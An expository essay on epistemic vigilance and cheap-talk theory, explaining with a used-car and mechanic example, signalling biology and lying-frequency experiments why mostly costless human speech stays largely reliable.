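# Epistemic vigilance and why cheap human speech is mostly reliable

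## Why is it puzzling that cheap speech is mostly reliable?

Epistemic vigilance is the set of mental processes by which people assess whether to believe what others tell them. It is studied as part of testimony, the knowledge people take from someone else's word instead of their own observation or reasoning. Almost everything a person knows about history, medicine or a party they missed comes from testimony. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people could not benefit from relying so heavily on one another's word without some such protection, because a speaker can misinform them by accident or on purpose. People now face the same question about whether to believe AI systems built on large language models, whose statements they treat as information or advice.

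A used-car dealer knows that a car's gearbox slips once the engine is hot, but a buyer won't find this out on a ten-minute test drive. Saying "it runs perfectly" takes no more effort than saying "the gearbox is going", and the lie is what sells the car. Speakers have similar incentives in many other conversations, such as a job interview or a colleague's account of a missed deadline. If lying takes no extra effort and often benefits the speaker, listeners should have stopped relying on speech long ago, yet they still rely on it and are mostly right to do so.

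### Cheap, honest, reliable

Economists call the dealer's patter cheap talk because a false message is no harder to produce than a true one and nothing binds the speaker to it. Farrell and Rabin (1996) note in *Cheap Talk* that such messages do not affect anyone's payoff directly, but people respond to them, and those responses can lead to large losses. The buyer, for example, may hand over $6,000 because of what the dealer said.

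Honesty means saying what one believes to be true, without intending to mislead. Competence means being in a position to know. Reliability is the share of a speaker's statements that are true, and it requires both honesty and competence. For example, a dealer can honestly say that the gearbox is fine and be wrong. Sperber and colleagues regard such errors as a smaller problem than conflicts of interest. Other people are mistaken about as often as oneself, and they know things one doesn't, so even blind reliance on their competence should be beneficial. A conflict of interest exists when the speaker gains if the listener believes something false, which gives the speaker a reason to lie.

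Misleading truths are hard to classify in these terms. A car dealer might truthfully say "It passed its inspection in March" to avoid mentioning that the gearbox failed in April. The dealer has not lied but has not been honest either, and the buyer is left with the same false belief that a lie would have produced. Because reliability measures only whether statements are true, a population can score high on it even if its members often mislead each other this way.

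### A game with two kinds of car

Suppose half the cars on the lot are good and half are bad, and only the dealer knows which. Every car sells for $6,000. A good one is worth $8,000 to the buyer and a bad one $2,000. The dealer makes a $1,000 profit on any sale.

| | Buyer buys | Buyer walks away |
|---|---|---|
| Car is good | dealer +$1,000, buyer +$2,000 | 0, 0 |
| Car is bad | dealer +$1,000, buyer −$4,000 | 0, 0 |

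Without any talk, buying would lose the buyer $1,000 on average (½ × $2,000 − ½ × $4,000), so the buyer doesn't buy.

Now suppose that dealers can say "good" or "bad", that they all start out truthful, and that all buyers believe them. Buyers take the good cars and leave the bad ones. Averaged over all visits, the buyer gains $1,000 and the dealer $500, so both do better than they did when dealers said nothing. But a dealer with a bad car earns nothing by saying "bad" and $1,000 by saying "good", so some of these dealers will start saying "good".

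Call the share who do so *q*. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a car described as good really is good becomes

P(good | "good") = ½ ÷ (½ + ½*q*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *q*).

At *q* = 0, the word "good" proves that the car is good. At *q* = ½, the chance that it is good drops to two thirds, where the buyer breaks even. Nothing stops *q* from rising further, because as long as buyers act on the word, every dealer with a bad car gives up $1,000 by telling the truth. At *q* = 1, the chance is one half, which is what the buyer believed before the dealer spoke. The word now carries no information, so the buyer ignores it, and the dealer has nothing to gain from saying one thing rather than another.

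Game theorists call this a babbling, or uninformative, equilibrium. It is an equilibrium because neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone. The dealers averaged $500 a visit when they told the truth and now make nothing, so they would gladly give up their ability to lie, but cheap talk gives them no way to commit to honesty. A buyer who ignores the report may still buy. If 80% of the cars were good, the buyer would expect to gain $800 and would buy no matter what the dealer said.

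The result does not depend on these particular figures. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of course notes from MIT, gives the general rule that if the speaker always wants the same one of two actions from the listener, every equilibrium is uninformative. Farrell and Rabin show that changing a single payoff can be enough to make speech uninformative. In their example, a firm wants to put able applicants in a demanding job and less able ones in an undemanding job. When each applicant prefers the job that suits them, applicants state their ability truthfully and the firm believes them. Farrell and Rabin then raise a low-ability applicant's payoff from the demanding job from 0 to 2, compared with 1 from the undemanding job. Everyone now claims high ability, so the firm learns nothing from the claim. Its initial 50-50 beliefs don't change, and it gives everyone the undemanding job.

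Babbling is always a possible equilibrium, even between people who want the same thing, because no one gains by listening to noise or by speaking carefully to someone who isn't listening. Farrell and Rabin find babbling absurd when people want the same thing, and it is hard to disagree. People who share a language start from what the words usually mean and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. In the car game, the answer gives them reason to distrust the speaker, but in real conversations it often gives them reason to trust. A passer-by, for example, gains nothing by sending a tourist the wrong way. Even a partial overlap of interests can let cheap talk carry some information, so a good deal of human truthfulness isn't puzzling.

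When people's interests do diverge, game theory seems too pessimistic about what they say to each other. Farrell and Rabin concede in a footnote that people lie less and question one another less than the theory suggests they should. They also cite a bargaining experiment by Valley and colleagues in which people who could talk to each other captured more of the available gains than the theoretical maximum for self-interested players with private information. Farrell and Rabin take this as a sign that some people tell the truth even when they have an incentive to lie.

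### Why listeners must gain on average

Talk could collapse even if nobody did Bayesian arithmetic. Sperber (2001), in *An Evolutionary perspective on testimony and argumentation*, makes a similar argument using natural selection. For communication to last in a species, both senders and receivers have to benefit. If speakers gained at the expense of listeners, selection would favour listeners who ignored them. Speakers would then gain nothing by speaking, so speech would disappear too. Fraser (2011), in *Costly signalling theories*, summarises the problem: "If everybody lies, nobody will listen, and if nobody listens, nobody will bother lying." The argument doesn't depend on genes. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Primates, Cephalopods, and the Evolution of Communication*, points out that trial-and-error learning, imitation and deliberate reflection can shape the habits of speakers and listeners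 in the same way, only faster.

Sperber's payoffs for a single exchange show why neither the speaker nor the listener can settle on a fixed policy. A speaker gains from being trusted, whether or not the message is true, and wastes effort if the listener distrusts it. A listener gains by trusting a true message, loses by trusting a false one, and gets nothing from distrust. Listeners who always trusted would be exploited, but never trusting would mean learning nothing from other people.

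Human speech has not collapsed, so listeners must benefit from it on average, but this does not require speech to be mostly true. If a listener gains *G* from acting on a true statement and loses *L* from acting on a false one, listening is beneficial whenever the share of true statements exceeds *L* ÷ (*G* + *L*). For the car buyer the threshold is two thirds. For a lost walker it can be tiny. Directions that save an hour when right and waste five minutes when wrong are worth following if more than one in thirteen is right. A species could therefore keep talking despite an enormous amount of lying. Sperber accepts this. He expects a significant proportion of the beliefs that people get from each other to be false, even when communication is working as it should, because speakers talk to produce effects on their listeners and the truth is only sometimes the best means. The evolutionary argument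 therefore establishes only a minimum level of reliability. It does not identify what keeps speech above that minimum, and it cannot explain why speech should be much more reliable than that.

Speakers' honesty is just as puzzling. Dessalles observes in *Human language* that giving honest information to competitors looks like a losing strategy in a Darwinian world. Speakers have reason to keep valuable information to themselves, and listeners have no reason to pay attention to worthless information. Bees and ants share useful information about their surroundings with their kin, but humans share it with nearly anyone.

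### Signals as manipulation

The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid saw no puzzle here, because he thought God had given people a propensity to speak the truth and a matching disposition to believe what they hear. In 1978 the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs took nearly the opposite view of animal signals. They argued that a signal evolves because it gets another animal to do what suits the signaller, and that its main function is to manipulate rather than inform.

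Krebs and Dawkins revised the idea in 1984 to give receivers an equal part, and Noble (1999), in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, explains the revised version. It starts with what Krebs and Dawkins call mind-reading. A dog notices that another dog bares its teeth before attacking, and learns to run when it sees teeth. This makes manipulation possible, since a weak dog can now scare off a rival by baring its teeth with no intention of fighting. Receivers grow sceptical, so signallers add growls and bristling hair. Krebs and Dawkins expected an arms race like this, with signals that take more and more effort, wherever interests conflict. When interests coincide, they expected receivers to be eager to be persuaded and signals to shrink to "conspiratorial whispers", which take as little effort as possible while still being detectable.

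Noble tested the prediction with game-theoretic models and evolutionary simulations and found only partial support for it. Signalling evolved only when it benefited both parties, and costly arms races did not develop in the simplest model. In a more complex simulation, signals became cheaper as the two parties' interests became more clearly aligned.

Human speech doesn't fit well into either half of this scheme. It takes as little effort as a whisper between allies, yet people use it all day with rivals, customers and employers.

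### Why expensive signals are not the answer

For animals with conflicting interests, the best-known solution is a signal that burdens the sender. Amotz Zahavi proposed this handicap principle in 1975, and the economist Michael Spence had modelled a similar idea a couple of years earlier. The standard example is the peacock's tail. In Zahavi's first version, as Fraser recounts it, a poor-quality male with a big tail would starve or be killed by a predator, so any male still alive with one had to be good. But a simple test of survival doesn't explain why peacocks' tails vary. In Zahavi's 1977 revision, each male grows as big a tail as his condition allows.

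A signal that burdens its sender stays honest only if the burden is heavier for animals with something to hide, or if those animals gain less from a successful bluff. The car dealer can meet this condition by offering a warranty. Suppose honouring one costs $100 on average for a good car and $1,500 for a bad one. A dealer with a good car offers it and still clears $900. A dealer with a bad car would lose $500 by offering it, and so doesn't. The buyer can therefore treat the warranty as evidence that the car is good, without having to trust the dealer.

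Saying "this car is good" takes the same effort whether or not the car is good. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, identify two features of language that keep the handicap principle from applying in its usual form. Learning to speak may be costly, but for someone who already can, one sentence costs about as much to produce as another. And the link between a word and its meaning is arbitrary, whereas in the usual handicap models the meaning of a signal depends on what it costs to make. Biologists also no longer think that honest signals in general must be costly, so we don't need to find hidden costs in honest speech to explain why it is reliable. Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues, in *Honest signalling made simple*, hold that handicaps are a valid explanation of some animal signals but that the general principle is false.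 The cost of lying deters liars, and honest signallers need not bear it.

If the act of speaking doesn't itself deter lying, something else must, and there are four main candidates. Listeners may check speakers and messages well enough that many lies gain the liar nothing. Liars may lose their reputation, so the dealer must weigh $1,000 today against losing customers next year. An assertion may commit the speaker, because a dealer who states flatly that the gearbox is sound takes responsibility for it and gives the buyer grounds for blame if it isn't. Or people may dislike lying, which game theorists include in the speaker's payoffs as a "lying cost".

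Sperber and colleagues stress listeners' vigilance in explaining why cheap speech is mostly reliable, while Michaelian, in *The Evolution of Testimony* (2013), gives more credit to speakers' honesty. The car game suggests that not every speaker would have to be honest. The buyer breaks even when half the dealers with bad cars lie, so if slightly more than half of them refused to lie for $1,000, "good" would again be worth acting on, even from a dealer the buyer had never met.

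## How often do people lie?

Most of what researchers know about everyday lying comes from people's reports of their own lies. For *Lying in Everyday Life* (DePaulo, Kashy and colleagues, 1996), 77 American college students and 70 people from the local community spent a week recording every lie they told and every conversation that lasted ten minutes or more. A lie meant any intentional attempt to mislead someone, even by saying something literally true. For example, a car dealer who said "It passed its inspection in March" to hide a gearbox failure in April would have had to record it. The only exception was saying "fine" in reply to a routine "How are you?"

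The students averaged 1.96 lies a day, or about one for every three conversations, and the community members averaged 0.97, or about one for every five. Each conversation contains many statements, so lies were a much smaller share of what people said. The community members had nearly six conversations a day, averaging about an hour each, so they told roughly one lie for every six hours of talk.

Most of these lies were minor. Participants rated their seriousness at a little over 3 on average, on a scale from 1 to 9, and said they would tell more than 70% of them again. One diary entry reads "Told her her muffins were the best ever." About twice as many lies served the liar as served someone else, but people told the self-serving ones more often to save face or avoid an argument than to get something. Only about a fifth of all lies were for personal advantage, such as money or convenience.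 The car dealer's lie was of this kind, and the community members told about one such lie every five days.

### A few people tell many of the lies

Most people say they tell no lies on a given day, even though the average is one or two. Serota, Levine and Boster (2010), in *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, asked 1,000 US adults in an online survey how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. The average was 1.65, but 59.9% reported none. Half of the lies came from 5.3% of respondents, and one person reported 53.

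A survey about a single day can't distinguish someone who rarely lies from someone who lies often but didn't that day. Over a full week, about 95% of the people in the diary studies told at least one lie. A single-day survey can also make someone who lied more than usual that day look like a habitual liar.

Timothy Levine, Kim Serota and Tony Docan-Morgan had more than 630 people report their lies every day for three months. According to UAB News (2021), the participants recorded about 116,000 lies, or roughly two per person per day. About three-quarters of them consistently told between zero and two a day. Around 6% averaged more than six a day, and the top 1% told more than 15. By these figures, the frequent liars must have told at least about a fifth of all the lies. The number of lies people told varied from day to day, but some people consistently lied far more than others.

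Scientific American's *This Is How Often People Lie in a Day* describes a survey of 205 people who averaged 1.08 lies a day, and again a few frequent liars pulled the average up. What counts as frequent lying may depend on the country. Oakland University reports that Serota defined it as more than two lies a day in the United States and more than four in the United Kingdom.

### What the counts miss

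People may underreport their own lies. DePaulo's participants estimated that they had written down about 90% of their lies, but DePaulo and colleagues suspected that people forgot some lies and didn't notice others. Serota and colleagues also thought that any bias would lead people to report too few. They were somewhat reassured that their survey average was no lower than the averages from diaries, because people usually report more of a sensitive behaviour in diaries than in questionnaires.

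A more serious problem is that a lie about muffins and a lie to hide an affair each count as one lie. DePaulo and colleagues say that their conclusions apply only to everyday lies, and that serious lies are much rarer and need a different method. Scientific American reports that people told everyday lies more often to strangers than to family members, but 53% of serious lies in a community sample and 72.7% in a student sample were told to close partners.

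Levine concludes from the three-month study that everyday communication is probably safer than people think. That seems right, but it does not extend to statements where the speaker has a lot to gain from lying. Suppose a car dealer makes 1,000 statements in a week, ten of them about faults that would ruin a sale. If the dealer lies about all ten and is otherwise truthful, 99% of the statements are honest, but the customers who bought those cars have still been cheated. Job interviews show how much the setting can matter. Serota and colleagues cite a study of undergraduate job candidates which estimated that outright lies occur in 28% to 75% of interviews. Even the bottom of this very wide range is above the community members' one lie per five conversations.

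To find out how people behave when a lie pays, researchers have to set up the temptation themselves.

### Lies that nobody can catch

In the standard experiment, a participant rolls a die in private, reports the number, and receives that many dollars. Someone who cared only about money would report a 6 every time. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but an honest group should average about 3.5, so the experimenter can see how far the group's average is from that.

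*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) pooled 90 studies that used dice, coins or similar draws, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. It put the results on a common scale, where 0 is what an honest group would earn and 1 is what a group would earn if everyone claimed the top prize. The average was 0.234, so people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. With a die that pays $1 to $6, average earnings would be about $4.09, compared with $3.50 if everyone were honest and $6 if everyone claimed the top prize.

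An average of $4.09 doesn't show how many people lied, so we can't conclude that three-quarters told the truth. A fifth of the participants always claiming a 6 could produce that average, but so could nearly three-fifths adding one to whatever they rolled. Some of this smaller-scale cheating did occur, since people reported more fives than a fair die would produce.

In *The Truth About Lies*, Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig combined 565 experiments to estimate how many people lied. For dice, they looked at reports of the lowest number, because nobody has a reason to claim a 1 without having rolled it. If everyone were honest, about 17% would report a 1. If only 8% do, about half of those who rolled a 1 must have lied. Across the die-roll experiments, the estimate was 52%. This is an upper bound for participants in general, because the people who rolled a 1 had the most to gain from lying.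 The estimate was 48% for tasks in which people overstated how many puzzles they had solved, and about 30% for coin tosses. Gerlach and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, and correcting for it would lower the coin-toss estimate.

Abeler and colleagues conclude that people lie "surprisingly little", while Gerlach and colleagues find that about half of people lie in some tasks. Their evidence overlaps a good deal, but Abeler's team measured how much money people gave up by not lying, while Gerlach's estimated how many people lied. Both results are far from what we would expect if people cared only about money.

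### Why people hold back

Low stakes don't seem to explain people's honesty in these tasks. The most that participants could gain by lying ranged from a few cents to $50, and Abeler and colleagues found that the amount made almost no difference. People didn't become less honest when they repeated the task, either.

Abeler and colleagues then ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out why people hold back from lying. In one, participants drew a winning or losing outcome from an urn and reported the result. When the share of winning outcomes rose from 10% to 60%, the share of people who lied to claim a win rose by almost 30 percentage points. If people disliked lying only because it meant saying something false, the odds shouldn't have mattered, since claiming a win after a losing draw is equally false at any odds. But a claimed win looks less suspicious when most draws win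 than when only one in ten does.

In another experiment, a computer made the draw, so the experimenters could later check each report. Participants stayed anonymous, but they exaggerated less than when nobody could check. A third experiment changed participants' beliefs about how other people reported, but this had no detectable effect on their own reports. Of the explanations Abeler and colleagues tested, only those that combined a wish to be honest with a wish to be seen as honest fitted the results. Heintz, Karabegovic and Molnar (2016) suggest in *The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance* that such preferences evolved because they help convince wary partners that one is worth cooperating with.

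People are therefore averse to lying, but part of that aversion depends on what an audience might think. Speakers are less deterred from lying when the lie would look like an ordinary truth, as "it runs perfectly" would from the dealer if most of the cars on the lot do run well.

### Lying to another person

The sender-receiver game, which Uri Gneezy introduced in 2005, is closer to a car sale than a die-roll experiment is, because one person has to decide whether to believe another. One player, the sender, learns how much each of two options would pay each player, then tells the other player, the receiver, which option will earn the receiver more. The receiver chooses without seeing the payoffs. Typically, the option that pays one player more pays the other less, so a sender who cared only about money and expected the receiver to follow the advice would lie every time.

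Gerlach and colleagues found that 51% of messages in these games were false, so senders told the truth much more often than simple self-interest would predict. But Matthias Sutter found in 2009 that some senders told the truth because they did not expect the receiver to follow their advice. Gerlach and colleagues count this as honest behaviour, but telling the truth in the hope of misleading the receiver is not honest in the usual sense.

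A receiver who knew the 51% figure would also have no use for the messages. About half of the senders resisted the temptation to lie, but with two options to choose from, a message that is false half the time is as informative as a coin toss.

The buyer in the used-car game is better off than this, because dealers with good cars have no reason to lie. But the buyer breaks even when half the dealers with bad cars lie, so at 51% the buyer would lose about $26 per purchase on average. If those dealers lied only 30% of the time, as people did in the coin-toss experiments, the buyer would gain about $615 per purchase. People's reluctance to lie is thus sometimes enough to make cheap talk worth trusting, but the lying rates measured in the laboratory fall on both sides of the break-even point.

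Stakes may also matter more in conversation than in die-roll tasks. Gerlach and colleagues note that Gneezy and Sutter both found more lying in sender-receiver games when the rewards were larger, while most of the die-roll and puzzle studies they cite found no such effect. We can't infer from these results what a dealer would do for $1,000.

### Situations and countries

*The science of honesty* (Shalvi, Levine and colleagues, 2025) sums up fifteen years of experiments by saying that people are "rather honest, but not always". A significant share of people will turn down as much as €150 rather than tell a single lie. People seem more willing to lie when they have a good excuse. In one version of the die-roll task, participants who rolled three times but were supposed to report only the first roll lied more than those who rolled once, apparently because reporting a 6 they had seen felt less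 like making it up. Online versions of this experiment have given mixed results. People also lie more when the lie benefits someone else. When two or more people had to lie together to get the money, about a fifth of 2,716 participants lied as much as they could.

The evidence on differences between countries is less clear. Shalvi and colleagues describe a study of 2,568 people in which participants from societies where rule-breaking is more common gave reports that looked much as if they had picked the best roll they saw. Using a much larger pool of data, Abeler and colleagues found that behaviour was quite stable across countries. These findings are compatible, since countries can differ while all remaining far from maximal lying. But the samples are lopsided. Gerlach and colleagues found that most of the experiments took place in the United States, Germany and other rich Western countries,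 and that about 77% of the experiments used university or college students.

Shalvi and colleagues see a bigger gap in the research. Most of these experiments involve people who act alone and know that nobody can catch them. This helps isolate the aversion to lying from the fear of punishment, but it makes the experiments a poor guide to how often people lie in ordinary life, where the chance of being caught is rarely zero and liars usually don't know how high it is.

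## How can costless signals stay honest when interests conflict?

In the used-car game, the dealer's word carried no information because the dealer wanted a sale whatever the state of the car. Many conflicts of interest are milder. A cautious mechanic may think a customer should always spend a little more on repairs than she would choose to, but not that she should replace a sound engine. The economist Thomas Schelling noted in 1960 that talk has different effects when interests coincide and when they are opposed. According to Wolitzky, thinking about the cases in between led to the standard model of cheap talk, from Sobel and Crawford's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982).

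### Vague messages survive

Suppose a car needs somewhere between $0 and $3,000 of work, with every amount equally likely, and only the mechanic knows how much. The customer wants to spend exactly what the car needs, and the mechanic wants her to spend $150 more. Each person's loss grows with the square of the distance between what she spends and their own ideal, so a $200 miss is four times as bad as a $100 miss.

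The customer can't rely on any exact figure the mechanic gives, even though the two of them disagree by only $150. If she took his figure at face value, he would say $1,050 when he had found $900 of work. If she subtracted $150 from whatever he said, he would say $1,200 instead.

Three rough categories do work:

| The mechanic says | Work the car needs | The customer spends |
|---|---|---|
| "minor" | $0 to $400 | $200 |
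| "moderate" | $400 to $1,400 | $900 |
| "major" | $1,400 to $3,000 | $2,200 |

The customer spends the midpoint of the range the mechanic names, because that is her best guess. Suppose the car needs $300 of work and the mechanic would like her to spend $450. If he says "minor", she spends $250 less than he wants, and if he says "moderate", she spends $450 more than he wants. He does better with "minor", which is the truth. He would like to exaggerate by $150, but he has no message that exaggerates by so little.

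The conflict of interest makes the mechanic's descriptions less precise. "Moderate" is true of every car he applies it to, but it covers a $450 job and a $1,350 job alike. The categories also get wider in the direction of his bias. "Minor" tells the customer the bill to within $400, but "major" leaves a range of $1,600.

### How much bias talk can bear

The cut-offs are easier to derive on a scale from 0 to 1, where the mechanic's bias, *b*, is 150 ÷ 3,000 = 0.05 and the cut-offs are 2/15 and 7/15. At a cut-off *t*, the mechanic must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, so his ideal, *t* + *b*, must be halfway between the two amounts the customer might spend. If the intervals on either side were equally long, the halfway point would be *t*. Raising it by *b* requires raising the upper midpoint by 2*b*, so the upper interval must be 4*b* longer than the lower one. A lecture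 from MIT OpenCourseWare gives this explanation.

With *N* messages and a first interval of length *x*, the intervals add up to

*Nx* + 4*b*(1 + 2 + … + (*N* − 1)) = *Nx* + 2*bN*(*N* − 1) = 1.

Since *x* must be greater than zero, *N* messages are possible only if *b* is less than 1/(2*N*(*N* − 1)). *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) gives this general threshold. At *b* = 0.05, three messages use up 0.6 of the scale and leave 0.4 to divide by three, so *x* = 2/15. Four messages would need 1.2, more than the whole scale, so three is the maximum.

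The mechanic can make use of two messages only if his bias is below 1/4, or $750 in this case. At 1/4 or above, he can convey nothing. Suppose he wants the customer to overspend by $750, and they use "small" for bills under $1,000 and "big" for the rest. She would spend $500 after "small" and $2,000 after "big". If the car needs $900, he would like her to spend $1,650, so he says "big". For any cut-off *t* in dollars, the point halfway between her two responses is *t*/2 + 750. His ideal at the cut-off is *t* + 750, which is always higher, so he prefers her larger response and will call some "small" jobs "big" wherever they draw the line.

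With a bias of only $150, both sides gain a good deal from the three words. A customer with no information would spend $1,500 every time. Her average squared error would be 1/12 on the 0-to-1 scale, the same as for uninformed receivers in *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark that uses this game to test language models as advisers. In dollars, her typical error (the square root of that average) would be about $866. The three words cut it to about $379. They also cut the mechanic's typical distance from his own ideal from about $879 to $407. That distance would be only $150 if he could commit to giving the exact figure, so he, like the car dealers, would be better off if he were unable to exaggerate.

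The two of them might still settle on a worse equilibrium, such as babbling or a two-word version with the cut-off at $1,200. Wolitzky describes work by Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008) that gives a reason to expect the most informative one. They assume that words have literal meanings and that larger claims go with larger bills, then add a penalty for lying and shrink it towards zero. In a case like the mechanic's, only the equilibrium with the most messages remains. The aversion to lying found in die-roll experiments could therefore help people reach the most informative equilibrium even when it is far too weak to stop anyone from lying for money.

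### When exact or comparative claims are credible

The vagueness in Crawford and Sobel's model depends on the speaker being able to exaggerate slightly. Suppose the bill can only be $0, $750, $1,500 or $2,250. A mechanic who wants the customer to overspend by $150 won't claim that a $0 job costs $750, because that would overshoot his ideal by $600. He can give the exact figure, and the customer can believe it. Many everyday facts come in steps like this. A friend who wants a guest to arrive ten minutes early has no reason to give the wrong day.

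Having more than one thing to discuss can also make a speaker credible. Wolitzky works through an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a buyer will take at most one of two goods, and the seller wants a sale but doesn't care which good is sold. The seller can credibly say which is better, though saying that both are wonderful would be useless. In the example, this comparison raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Utgoff (2005), in *Credible Signaling in the “Letter of Recommendation” Game*, finds something similar when a professor recommends two students: ranking them can be credible when scoring them separately wouldn't be, although a ranking conveys less.

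This kind of honesty is fragile because the seller has to be exactly indifferent between the two messages. Wolitzky points out that small changes in the seller's preferences might therefore decide what the seller says. For example, a dealer who gets a secret bonus for selling the blue car will praise it.

### The cost of a false signal

Partly shared interests won't keep a dealer honest when he has one bad car to sell. Honesty then requires a penalty for lying that doesn't also fall on telling the truth. Lachmann and colleagues worked out how this is possible.

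Their simplest example has signallers of different quality, all of whom want others to think them better than they are. The cost *D* of a signal depends on the signaller's true quality, *q*, and the quality claimed, *s*:

*D*(*q*, *s*) = 0 if *s* ≤ *q*, and infinite if *s* > *q*.

Costless signals can stay honest if animals can safely claim any quality up to their true one but would die if they claimed more. Each animal then claims the highest quality it safely can, which is its true quality. A biologist measuring the cost of these signals would find none, even though only the threat of death keeps them honest.

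Real penalties are rarely infinite or so abrupt, but they don't have to be to keep signals honest. Lachmann and colleagues found smooth cost curves that also maintain honesty in two standard models of costly signalling, one about choosing mates and the other about chicks begging for food, with honest signals costing almost nothing in both. Honesty depends on how steeply the cost rises just past the truth compared with what the exaggeration would gain.

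Researchers testing such a theory have to find out what happens to a cheat. Chisausky and colleagues give the example of paper wasps, whose facial markings indicate how well they fight. The markings probably take very little to produce, but other wasps are much more aggressive towards a weak wasp with a strong wasp's face.

Later work has moved further from the language of costs. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) emphasises trade-offs, in which a signaller gives up something in one respect to gain in another. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* reports a test of this with human participants, comparing the effect of costs alone with that of trade-offs that differ between high- and low-quality senders. The earlier point still holds, since a dishonest signal must still be a bad deal for the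 sender.

### Peacocks, sparrows and sentences

Lachmann and colleagues compare two birds to explain where costless signals should appear. A peacock's tail is costly to produce. A male sparrow's black bib, which indicates how well he would do in a fight, is not, though they note that this example is somewhat contentious. Both birds have reason to exaggerate. A peahen can't check a male's genetic quality before she mates, because it shows up only later and unreliably in her offspring. But a sparrow that doubts a rival's bib can move closer or, at worst, start a fight, and other sparrows attack birds whose bibs overstate their strength.

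They predict that animals will use conventional signals, whose meaning doesn't depend on their production cost, when interests coincide or when receivers can verify the claim. Otherwise they expect costly signals. Speech is conventional in this sense, so it should work best for claims that listeners can check. A seller's claim that "the gearbox is sound" is like the sparrow's bib, because the buyer will soon find out whether it's true. A job applicant's "I'd never leave you for a competitor" is closer to the peacock's case, because the employer can't easily check it.

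Listeners can also be selective about which false claims they punish. In an example from Lachmann and colleagues, a dealer is selling a car that does 20 miles per gallon. If the dealer says 30, a buyer who discovers the truth may sue, throw a punch or tell everyone about it. If the dealer says 10, the claim is just as false, but the buyer is unlikely to be angry. Listeners punish the harm more than the falsehood, which may be why people were so relaxed about the minor lies in the diary studies.

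Listeners can punish a dishonest sentence as a whole, while a built-in production cost applies to each word separately. Lachmann and colleagues imagine a language with six words (goat, rabbit, apple, one, two and three), which a man uses to ask a relative for food. To stop him from asking for two goats when he needs one, the word "two" would have to be costly to say. But then "apple, two" would cost him more than two apples are worth, and he would never say it. No set of costs for individual words makes all nine possible requests both honest and worth making. A relative who punishes greedy requests avoids this problem, because the punishment can depend on the whole sentence. Lachmann and colleagues conclude that language could start building sentences out of reusable words only once the meaning of a signal was separate from whatever kept it honest.

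This arrangement is vulnerable to listeners' mistakes. If sparrows often misread each other's bibs, honest birds get into harmful fights. Lachmann and colleagues therefore expect socially imposed penalties to favour precise and redundant signals. In the mechanic's case, by contrast, a conflict of interest made messages vaguer.

They also call their account of language a sketch and leave open why anyone would bother to punish a liar. Suing a dealer takes time, and a punisher who starts a fight can get hurt. People can punish a liar with less effort and risk by no longer believing them.

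### Crying wolf without a witness

If the same two individuals meet repeatedly, a lie today can make the receiver less likely to believe the liar later. Rich and Zollman (2015), in *Honesty through repeated interactions*, note that earlier models of this kind, including one by Silk, Kaldor and Boyd (2000), assumed that the receiver always learns afterwards whether the signal was honest. That is often unrealistic. A parent bird that feeds a begging chick may never find out whether the chick was hungry.

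Rich and Zollman show that a parent bird can keep a chick's begging honest without being able to tell when the chick is hungry. Suppose a chick is hungry on three days out of ten. The parent tracks how often the chick begs, feeds it on request as long as it begs on no more than three days in ten, and ignores it if it begs more often. The chick would like food every day, but it gains more from a meal when it is hungry, so it does best to save its requests for those days. Every request is then honest, even if begging takes no effort.

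The same check works on people. A driver may not know whether her brake pads needed replacing in March, but if she notices that one garage finds something seriously wrong at every visit, she can stop believing its mechanics without ever catching them in a lie.

Evidence from animals is mixed. Rich and Zollman cite experiments in which primates and some rodents adjusted their responses to alarm calls according to how often the caller gave them, though meerkats seem to be an exception. Common cuckoo chicks are a harder case because they manipulate their reed warbler foster parents by begging more often than a reed warbler chick would, and the parents keep responding. Most experiments on begging have tested only levels normally seen in the wild, so they can't show whether parents would ignore a chick that begged far more.

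### When does a lie pay?

Lachmann and colleagues expected people to turn to costly signals when the gain from deceit exceeds the expected penalty. If the penalty is that others stop believing the liar, a simple calculation shows when the gain is larger.

Suppose a speaker gains *v* in every round in which the listener believes them. The speaker gives the next round a weight *δ* (delta) between 0 and 1, which reflects both impatience and the chance that the two will never meet again. A lie would bring an extra gain *g* today. With probability *p* the listener finds out, and from then on never believes the speaker. The liar then loses *v* in every later round, and the total loss is

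*L* = *δv* + *δ*²*v* + *δ*³*v* + … = *δv* ÷ (1 − *δ*).

Lying does not pay when

*g* < *p* × *L*.

This is the deterrence condition. If *v* = 1, *δ* = 0.9, *p* = 0.5 and *g* = 3, the loss from exposure is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. The expected loss is half of that, 4.5, which is more than 3, so the speaker does better to tell the truth. The next table shows the same lie when exposure is less likely or the future matters less.

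| *δ* | *p* | *L* | *p* × *L* | Does a lie worth 3 pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 9 | 4.5 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 9 | 2.7 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

With *δ* at 0.9, lying becomes worthwhile when the chance of exposure falls below one third. With *p* at 0.5, it becomes worthwhile when *δ* falls below about 0.86. If *δ* is simply the chance of another meeting, that small drop from 0.9 to 0.86 cuts the number of further meetings the speaker expects from nine to about six. At 0.8, the speaker expects four.

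The condition also depends on how much the speaker would gain by lying. A speaker facing a loss of 4.5 won't tell a lie worth 3 but will tell one worth 5. So years of honesty about small things are weak evidence of whether someone will be honest when the stakes are high.

### What the penalty depends on

The threat of permanent disbelief is believable because babbling is always an equilibrium, even though the listener also loses a useful source. But both would gain by restoring trust, and if the listener forgives too early, the threat no longer deters lying. In the example above, she has to disbelieve the speaker for at least 11 rounds to make a lie worth 3 unprofitable.

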